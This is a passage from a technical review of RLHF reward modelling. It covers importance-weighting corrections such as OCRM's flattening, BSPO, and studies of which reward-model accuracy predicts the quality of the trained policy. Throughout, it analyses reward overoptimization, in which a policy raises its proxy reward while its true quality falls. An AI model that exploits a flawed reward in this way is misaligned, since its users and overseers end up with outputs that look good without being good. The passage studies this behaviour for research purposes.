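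These small changes multiply over the length of a response. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the logarithm of π/μ varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.25. The log-ratio of the whole response then has a variance of 100 × 0.25² = 6.25. If it is roughly normal, the average of w² is e^6.25 for a response and e^12.5, or about 270,000, for a pair. The 278,496 comparisons would then have an effective sample size of about one.

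The KL divergence in this example is 3.1, about the same as for best-of-64, where the same dataset is worth 270 comparisons. Best-of-64 weights can't exceed 64, but a product of 100 token ratios has no such limit, so a few very large weights dominate the total.

For any target, the usable share of pairs is also at most e^(−2·KL), because the average of w² under μ equals the average of w under the target, which is at least e^KL. In the experiments with the PET reward model, an ordinary policy trained with a KL penalty ended at a divergence of 9.2. At that divergence, matching one new comparison would take about 100 million old ones.

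Developers could avoid this by basing the weights on reward rank alone, but the target would then be a policy that differs from μ only in how often it earns each reward. That target would not include new patterns of wording, which may be what the reward model scores incorrectly.

### Flattening changes the target

Engineers can make weights more even by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. This is called flattening, and it also changes the target. Multiplying μ by the flattened weight gives

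μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y))^η = μ(y)^(1−η) · π(y)^η.

The target is π when η = 1 and μ when η = 0. For values in between, it is a policy part of the way from μ to π. In the bread example, η = 0.5 gives a best fit of c = 0.45, between the 0.75 for μ and the 0.20 for π.

At the optimum of KL-penalised training, π is proportional to μ·exp(r/β), so the flattened target is proportional to μ·exp(η·r/β). Training with a penalty of β/η instead of β would produce this same target. Flattening therefore corrects toward a policy that is much closer to μ than the one being trained.

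Flattening also shifts weight between prompts. The original weights average 1 for each prompt, and flattening lowers that average, usually most for prompts on which the policy has changed most. Unless engineers rescale the weights within each prompt, flattening gives less influence to the prompts that most need correction.

#### How far OCRM moves the target

A pair whose two log-ratios add up to 50 has a raw weight of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. With η set to 0.001, OCRM reduces this to e^0.05, or about 1.05.

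The largest possible weight was even smaller in the main runs. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90% data distribution and 10% target distribution, so no ratio could exceed 10. They then flattened the ratio by raising it to the power 0.001, which turns 10 into about 1.002. The correction could therefore increase a comparison's weight by at most about 0.2%.

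Flattening could reduce weights somewhat more. The old responses come from μ, so most of them are less likely under π than under μ. Suppose the log-ratio of a response is roughly normal and the KL divergence from μ is 25. A typical old pair then has a log-ratio of about −50, with a standard deviation of 10. After flattening, most weights lie between 0.94 and 0.96. Multiplying every weight by 0.95 doesn't change which reward model fits best, so only the differences of about 1% between weights can have an effect.

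The Pythia 1B runs used β = 0.05. With η = 0.001, the formula above gives a target policy trained with a penalty of 50, which would be almost indistinguishable from μ.

Ackermann and colleagues justify such a small η by describing η = 0.001 as roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios, which they suggest as a guideline. But responses in their chatbot experiments have 106 tokens, so the geometric mean is the product of the ratios raised to the power 1/106, which corresponds to an η of about 0.009. Their value is about a ninth of that and would give the geometric mean for a response of 1,000 tokens. With η = 1/106, the pair with a log-ratio of 50 would get a weight of 1.6 instead of 1.05.

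They also tested larger values on the summarisation task with one correction. In the table, "mixture" means the denominator with 10% of the target distribution.

| η | Denominator | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | mixture | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | μ only | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | μ only | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | μ only | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | μ only | 72.2% |
| PPO without correction | – | 64.4% |

Every value of η beat ordinary PPO, but the win rate did not rise as the target moved toward π. The differences between values follow no pattern and are about as large as one would expect from single runs on this task, although Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the choice of η has a noticeable effect.

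A loss of precision probably doesn't explain why the larger values of η failed to help. In the example with a KL divergence of 25, η = 0.03 gives weights that vary by about 30%, and the effective sample size is still 91% of the full dataset. The correction at η = 0.03 would therefore be real but mild, with little loss of precision. Yet the resulting policy was no better than the one from η = 0.001, which applies almost no correction.

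#### What is left of the evidence for the current policy

OCRM's gains over PPO with language models are therefore not good evidence for setting q = π. The target distribution for its reward model was almost identical to μ, so the gains more likely come from the moving KL reference and from fitting a second reward model. Weights that differ by 1% could still change what a neural network learns, but shuffling the training data could too.

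Ackermann and colleagues also found that OCRM's performance declined gradually and stayed above PPO's as they reduced the number of comparisons, which fits this explanation. Correcting toward a distant policy would leave very few usable comparisons in a small dataset, and the reward model should then become erratic. With nearly equal weights, the reward model loses no more precision from having fewer comparisons than an ordinary one does.

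The best evidence for the current policy as a target is their two-dimensional experiment, which used raw weights.

### When the target matters at all

Reweighting makes the reward model's estimates less precise in exchange for a better fit to the target distribution, which helps only if the model is misspecified. The general problem is what statisticians call covariate shift, where the inputs (here, pairs of responses) change between training and use, but their relation to the labels (here, people's choices) stays the same.

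Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out the basic theory of weighting for this problem in 2000. As Ge and colleagues recount, he showed that if the model is well specified, meaning some setting of its parameters is exactly right, no weighted fit is more precise than the unweighted one in large samples. The correct parameters are the same for every target, so weighting only adds noise.

Ge and colleagues extend this to finite samples and to every possible method, weighted or not. For a well-specified model fitted to n examples, they show that the error on the target distribution shrinks in proportion to

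Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S is the Fisher information of the training data, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter. I_T measures how much an error in each parameter matters on the target. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. No method, even one designed with knowledge of the target, can improve on the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor.

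The importance weights don't appear in this result, so it holds however large they are. For example, in a linear model with 100 independent normal features of variance 1, a target that shifts the mean vector by a distance of 5 raises the trace from 100 to 125, so the error grows by only a quarter. The average squared importance weight for the same shift is e^25, or about 72 billion, which would make a weighted fit useless.

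One of the paper's examples is logistic regression, which is equivalent to Bradley–Terry training when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In this example, too, the error grows with the square of the shift rather than exponentially. The proof requires a very large sample, but Ge and colleagues say a smaller one may be enough.

A well-specified model needs old comparisons that vary in each relevant feature. If only 1% of pairs have one response that cites a source and one that doesn't, the data determine the effect of citations about as precisely as a dataset one hundredth the size in which every pair differs this way. With 278,496 comparisons, that is still nearly 2,800 pairs. A weighted fit needs whole responses that the target policy would be likely to write, which are much rarer.

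#### How wrong the model has to be

When the model is misspecified, however, Ge and colleagues show that the weighted fit can be consistent where the unweighted fit is not. Their guarantee for weighting requires a cap on the weights. They also show that no method beats weighting by more than a constant factor, but only in specially chosen cases.

Researchers disagree about whether real reward models are misspecified enough for this to matter. Ackermann and colleagues assume misspecification, while Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. The two views are compatible, because a model can be misspecified by too little to justify the noise that weighting adds.

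A rough calculation shows how the two compare. An unweighted fit with d parameters loses about d/(2n) to noise, plus a fixed amount B because it aims at the wrong distribution. If comparisons are about equally informative everywhere, a weighted fit loses about d/(2n) times the average squared weight and avoids B. Weighting is therefore better once

n > d · (average of w² − 1) / (2B).

In the bread example, the reward model has one parameter, the average squared weight of a pair is 2.7, and targeting μ instead of π raises the loss by 0.07. Weighting starts to help after about a dozen comparisons. Suppose instead that a reward model has 1,000 effective parameters and targeting the wrong distribution raises the loss by 0.01. With β = 0.1 and weights based on rank, weighting helps only after 1.2 million comparisons, and for best-of-64 only after 52 million. The numbers for the larger model are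 invented, but the example shows why a correction that works in a small model can fail in a large one even if both models are misspecified.

#### Weights in deep networks

Neural networks raise a further difficulty because they can often fit every training label. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, point out that importance weights normally work by determining which examples a model gets wrong. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to miss somewhere, and the weights determine where. If a network gets every training example right, there are no errors for the weights to shift.

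Earlier theoretical work on simple linear models had suggested that when a line can separate two classes perfectly, the boundary's final position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Training keeps making the model more confident, because that always lowers the loss. The examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss, and the boundary moves toward the position that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

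Byrd and Lipton found similar behaviour in networks for images and text. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 pictures and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test pictures labelled as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a picture's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

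The result held even with 5% of the pictures deliberately mislabelled, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples also had a lasting effect. A target that drops comparisons, such as the high-reward tail, might therefore influence a deep reward model more reliably than one that only gives them less weight.

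These experiments weighted whole classes and didn't correct for a change in the inputs, so they don't show exactly what would happen to a reward model. The effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to disappear in BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four. Reward models typically train for only a few passes, so the weights should still affect them. But the strength of that effect would depend on when training stops, so engineers who computed exact weights for π might get a reward model fitted to something between μ and π, much as they do with flattening.

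Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, responded with a theoretical account of these findings, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach and the margins by which a network separates its examples. As *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes this account, when the number of training steps is limited, weights can affect performance on new data both by changing the margins and by balancing the training and target distributions. Weighting can therefore still be useful for a deep network, but the simple argument that weights of π/μ produce a reward model fitted to π doesn't carry over.

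### Keeping the policy where the data are

If the old comparisons don't cover the policy's responses, developers can instead keep the policy close to responses that are covered. A KL penalty does this crudely, since it discourages every move away from the starting policy, including moves toward responses that are well represented in the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to discourage only moves toward responses outside that data.

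Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), has three main steps:

1. Train the reward model to predict the next token of the responses in its training data as well as to score them. The predictions estimate μ one token at a time.
2. During reinforcement learning, mark a token as unsupported if this estimate gives it a probability below 1 in 10,000.
3. Train the value function, which PPO uses to judge partial responses, to give a very low fixed value to any text that has just added an unsupported token. For other tokens, use the ordinary training target.

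The policy then learns to avoid unsupported tokens but can otherwise optimise the proxy reward. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version keeps improving until it reaches the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. The theorem doesn't protect against errors in the proxy reward on responses that the data support.

They first tested whether the proxy is less accurate on responses with unsupported tokens. They paired responses generated during ordinary PPO with responses from the initial policy. When the PPO response contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs, about as often as on its own test set. When it contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%. Two repetitions gave 71.6% against 62.3% and 74.8% against 59.0%. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training continued,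 so part of the gap could come from other changes late in training.

In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on them. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and ended higher than that of PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and methods that combine several reward models. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where the KL penalty had failed to prevent it. This suggests that distance from the starting policy is a poor measure of where a reward model can be trusted.

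In a separate test, GPT-4o judged the responses in place of humans. After 158 steps, BSPO's responses beat the starting model's 62% of the time, while PPO's won 47%, down from 51% at step 79. BSPO worked about equally well with thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but improved more slowly with values outside that range. It still outperformed the other methods when Dai and colleagues added 15% label noise, although every method's gold reward was lower.

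One weakness of BSPO's test for support is that a response can consist entirely of supported tokens and still be unlike anything in the data. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, every token passes, but the whole response would practically never appear under μ. Dai and colleagues also note that prompts can be unfamiliar, in which case the reward model may not score any response reliably.

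BSPO also wouldn't help with answer D in the bread example. D makes up 2% of the data, so its tokens are well supported, and the policy could still learn to write it. Reweighting is better suited to this kind of error because the old data contain comparisons that can be used to correct it, while BSPO is better suited to responses that have no such comparisons.

### Buying the missing labels

Keeping the policy close to the data also rules out good responses that μ would never write. To let the policy use them safely, developers need new labels, and the effective sample size roughly indicates how many. Reweighting all 278,496 old comparisons toward pairs of best-of-64 winners gives about the same precision as 270 new comparisons of such winners. Generating those pairs would take about 35,000 responses, roughly a third of what OCRM generates in one stage of PPO. For the target with β = 0.1,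 about 11,000 new comparisons would match the precision of the reweighted old ones.

Even so, 270 comparisons are too few to train a good reward model, especially since many pairs of winners are close in quality and their labels are noisy. But that figure measures only what remains after reweighting, not the value of the whole dataset. With equal weights, the reward model still learns from all 278,496 comparisons about features that ordinary responses share with winners, and if the model is nearly well specified, most of what it learns applies to winners too.

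Developers can therefore keep the old comparisons at equal weight and add new ones from the target, but the new ones need enough influence to change the reward model. Adding 1,000 comparisons to OCRM's dataset would hardly change a misspecified reward model, because they would make up only 0.4% of the training loss. Giving each new comparison a weight of 30 would raise their combined share to about 10%, and the combined dataset would still have an effective sample size of about 80,000.

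## Which accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

Even if developers could use the old labels to correct a reward model for any target distribution, they would still need to know which target gives the best policy. One test is to measure the accuracy of many reward models on comparisons from several distributions, then use each model to train a policy or select responses. If one target is right, accuracy on comparisons from it should best predict the quality of the resulting policies.

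Reward models that are accurate on one distribution tend to be accurate on others. Suppose ten reward models learn from the same comparisons, but with different shares of the labels flipped. The models with more wrong labels will do worse on ordinary responses, on best-of-n winners and on the high-reward tail. Accuracy on any of these would then predict policy quality, even if only one of them affected the policy. So a high correlation between accuracy on a distribution and policy quality doesn't show that refitting a reward model toward that distribution would improve the policy it trains. Reweighting usually gains accuracy on some responses by losing it on others, so the most useful evidence comes from reward models that are better on one distribution and worse on another.

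### Whose responses to test on

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a design much like the one just described. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they improved it with either best-of-1,280 or PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the result as

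(gold reward gained by using the proxy) / (gold reward gained by using the gold model itself),

so a value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the truth.

The table shows how well accuracy on different test responses predicted this ratio. The figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. RewardBench is a public benchmark with responses from many models.

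| Source of the test responses | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B (the starting policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that developers may not need to test the reward model on the policy's own responses. For best-of-n, accuracy on those responses was the worst predictor of policy quality, even though best-of-n selects its output from them. For PPO it was the best predictor, but its correlation with policy quality was only 0.04 higher than the next best. Correlations varied more than that between PPO experiments. When Wen and colleagues later varied the KL penalty with the same reward models, the correlation without a penalty was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment.

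The Llama-3-8B row gives accuracy on responses from the policy before training, which is μ among the five targets. The study never measured accuracy on the trained policies' responses, so it gives no reason to prefer μ to the current policy, π.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies, which is rare because it is expensive. They built two test sets, together called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One contains 16,038 votes on 20 leading models of the time, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and all the responses to a prompt come from the same model. Gui and colleagues later used this second set in their best-of-n tests.

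They then used nine public reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the winner and one at a random rank became the loser. DPO trained a policy on each reward model's pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best. Average accuracy on the test sets had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' ratings. Using a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

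Comparisons between other models' responses therefore predicted better than comparisons within one model's responses. But the first comparisons were labeled with human votes from the same website as the final ratings and most of the training prompts, while the labels for the second record only whether an answer is correct. After Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the human votes predicted them slightly less well, and the correctness labels predicted them as well as before. The human votes may have predicted better because they matched the judges' tastes, and reweighting responses can't create that match.

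Nine reward models is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.77 from nine points is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category. The policies' ratings ranged only from 1172 to 1216, each uncertain by about 10 points, and four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model. Training used a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, so a policy couldn't gain reward by finding new responses that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues warn that a reward model might need different qualities for PPO.

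### Better for best-of-n, worse for PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that PPO does. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real users, and responses from 20 models. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model rates every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers to others.

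They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model made little difference.

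Next, they trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by starting model and training prompts.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own family, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
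| Policy's own family, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Within the first group, PPO worked as well with a reward model that scored 50 on the benchmark as with one that scored 69. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting from 16 responses, but PPO with one of them barely improved the policy. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.7 across all 17 reward models and about −0.7 without the three poor ones.

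In one comparison, three reward models had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, and differed only in their starting model. One started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the other two from the policy itself. The Llama-based model scored about 10 points higher on the benchmark, but its PPO result was 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the other two. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty for the reward models from outside the policy's family, but the gap remained.

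Best-of-16 only selects among responses from the starting policy, while PPO changes what the policy writes. A reward model from the same family may generalise better to those new responses, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure any reward model's accuracy on them. They found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own family. A reward model built on Llama could therefore pull the policy toward a style that the policy handles less well, though they didn't test this either. Whatever the cause, the effect comes from the network that the reward model started from, which reweighting the comparisons doesn't change.

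The data also mattered when the starting model stayed the same. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data gave PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7, while the two trained only on the public Skywork collection gave 57.0 and 58.5, despite higher benchmark scores. The Tulu data include responses from the policy and use the same prompts as PPO, so this result supports correcting toward the policy. But the Tulu set is also more than three times as large and has different labels and prompts, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the source of the responses contributed. Training on both sets gave results between 59.8 and 60.4, so adding the Skywork data did no visible harm.

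All these PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't distinguish a reward model that let the policy deteriorate after its peak from one that didn't. They are better evidence of how much a policy can improve under a reward model than of how well the reward model resists overoptimization.

#### The mix of prompts

Matching prompts may matter as much as matching responses. When Wen and colleagues split their results by subject, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the quality of best-of-n on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, matching the subject no longer helped, and the correlation for mathematics was 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's responses to others.

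None of the five targets accounts for a difference between the prompts in the old comparisons and those in policy training. The usual importance weight assumes the prompts are the same. If they differ, the weight needs another factor for how much more often each prompt appears in policy training than in the old comparisons, and developers would have to estimate it.

### Which part of the ranking to test

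To test whether accuracy among the best responses matters most, Wen and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt, sorted them by gold reward and divided them into bins. They built test sets that paired a better response from one bin with a worse response from another. Accuracy on comparisons between good and middling responses best predicted the results of PPO, while accuracy on comparisons between middling and poor responses best predicted the results of best-of-1,280. They suggest that PPO depends more on the reward model's accuracy among good responses because it moves the policy further.

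The PPO result partly supports a target in the gold tail, although the most useful comparisons had only one response near the top. The best-of-n result is hard to reconcile with any argument for correcting toward winners. On average, the winner of 1,280 draws is in the top 0.1% of the proxy ranking, so accuracy on middling and poor responses should hardly matter.

One possible explanation is that the flipped labels make a reward model worse everywhere, so the best test may be the one that detects label noise most clearly. Comparisons between excellent responses detect it poorly because even the better reward models are often close to guessing on them. The bins are also based on gold reward, while best-of-n exposes errors at high proxy reward.

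Other evidence on accuracy among the top-ranked responses is also mixed. In the rubric experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the rubric with the highest accuracy on high-reward responses didn't produce the best policy. Gui and colleagues found that a measure restricted to the highest-scoring responses was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap on n would help.

### Why equal accuracy can give different policies

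Accuracy would be enough if errors were simple. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and ρ² is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward. Then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and selecting for high proxy reward raises the gold reward by ρ² for every point of proxy reward gained. Wen and colleagues derive this relationship as an integral and solve it numerically, but it reduces to the formula above. With 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and with 83% accuracy, three quarters is. Two reward models with equal accuracy would therefore have the same share of real gains, and the gold reward would never fall.

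Their best-of-n results included reward models far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as they drew more responses. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The proxies must have made larger or more systematic errors on some responses than on others, and accuracy averaged over all comparisons doesn't show where those errors are.

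*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) advises benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool, not as the end goal. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same reward causes no overoptimization, since it never makes the gold reward fall, but the policy also learns nothing from it.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), reports that the results of optimised policies correlate strongly with scores on its benchmark, RewardMATH, but only weakly with scores on RewardBench. The paper recommends comparing similar solutions and comparing one solution against many. The advice on similarity supports choosing a target distribution over pairs rather than single responses, because similarity is a property of a pair. But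 two solutions that differ in one line can have very different gold rewards if that line makes one of them wrong. Such a pair is not a near-tie, and a single vote from a competent judge would usually settle the order. The benchmarks also differ in subject and several design choices, so the correlations don't show how much of the difference between them comes from using similar solutions.

Comparing more responses per prompt also helped slightly in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. Going from two responses to five raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When they added realistic label noise and held the number of comparisons constant, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

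### Accurate judges that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct case of more accurate reward models being less useful for training a policy. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better, instead of giving each a score. The paper compares two kinds. "Thinking" models write their reasoning before the verdict and are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. "Answer-Only" models write only the verdict and are trained to imitate correct ones.

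The task was creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge was trained on pairs of human-written Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, which were used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These judges supplied the preferences for training policies with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two new responses from the current policy and trains it on the judge's choice between them.

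On human-written stories, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But policies trained with the Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two thirds of comparisons. When Raychev and colleagues resampled the recorded comparisons, the lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight settings. The resampling doesn't account for variation between training runs, since each setting had only one run per kind of judge.

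One of the Thinking runs shows overoptimization clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. According to the gold judge, the policy at step 320 would beat the policy at step 460 about 85% of the time.

The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as answer format. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints of a single Thinking judge, with the same labels and network. The judge's accuracy on human-written stories rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained a better policy, at least in this run.

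#### What a wrong label does to the update

Raychev and colleagues offer a short calculation that could explain the gap. Take a pair of responses and let Δ be the amount by which the policy favours the better one, measured in log-probability relative to a reference policy. With the right label, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). With the label reversed, it is −log σ(−βΔ). Subtracting the gradients gives

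gradient with the wrong label − gradient with the right label = β·∇Δ,

because σ(βΔ) and σ(−βΔ) add up to 1. A wrong label therefore shifts the update by an amount that depends on the pair. If one judge's mistakes fall on pairs with small or opposing values of ∇Δ, they do little damage. If another judge makes equally many mistakes and they all point the same way, the policy learns them.

The judges also affect which pairs the policy trains on. Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and training drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. Two judges with the same accuracy could therefore produce different training sets.

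Raychev and colleagues call this only a possible explanation, because they didn't keep the margins and gradients for individual pairs and so couldn't measure it. If it is right, it favours measuring accuracy on pairs from the current policy, especially pairs that would move the policy a long way in a consistent direction. The five targets depend only on probabilities and rewards, so none of them takes that direction into account.

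#### How far to trust the reversal

The gold judge is an Answer-Only model and, like all the other judges, belongs to the Qwen3 family. It may therefore share biases with the other Answer-Only judges that are unrelated to writing quality. Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies from two of the settings, and it preferred the Answer-Only policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show that either policy is better. Highly rated policies could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line.

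Even if the reversal is real, it concerns only accuracy on human-written stories, which stand in for μ here. It shows that accuracy on the old distribution can mislead, but not which distribution would give a better prediction of policy quality. Raychev and colleagues would have needed to know how often each judge agreed with the gold judge on the policies' own stories. They tried to reconstruct this from saved files but couldn't reliably match verdicts to responses, so they didn't use the results.

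### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

None of these experiments fits the same reward model to the same labels under two different targets. The checkpoint experiment with the Thinking judge keeps the labels and network the same and varies only the length of training. The swap between Tulu and Skywork data keeps the network the same but changes the prompts, responses and labels. Razin and colleagues also changed the comparisons when they mixed the policy's own pairs with pairs from other models.

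The flattening test by Ackermann and colleagues comes closest, because it kept the comparisons fixed and changed only their weights. But even the largest η moved the target only 3% of the way from μ to π in log-probability, so even a correct target might not visibly change the win rate.
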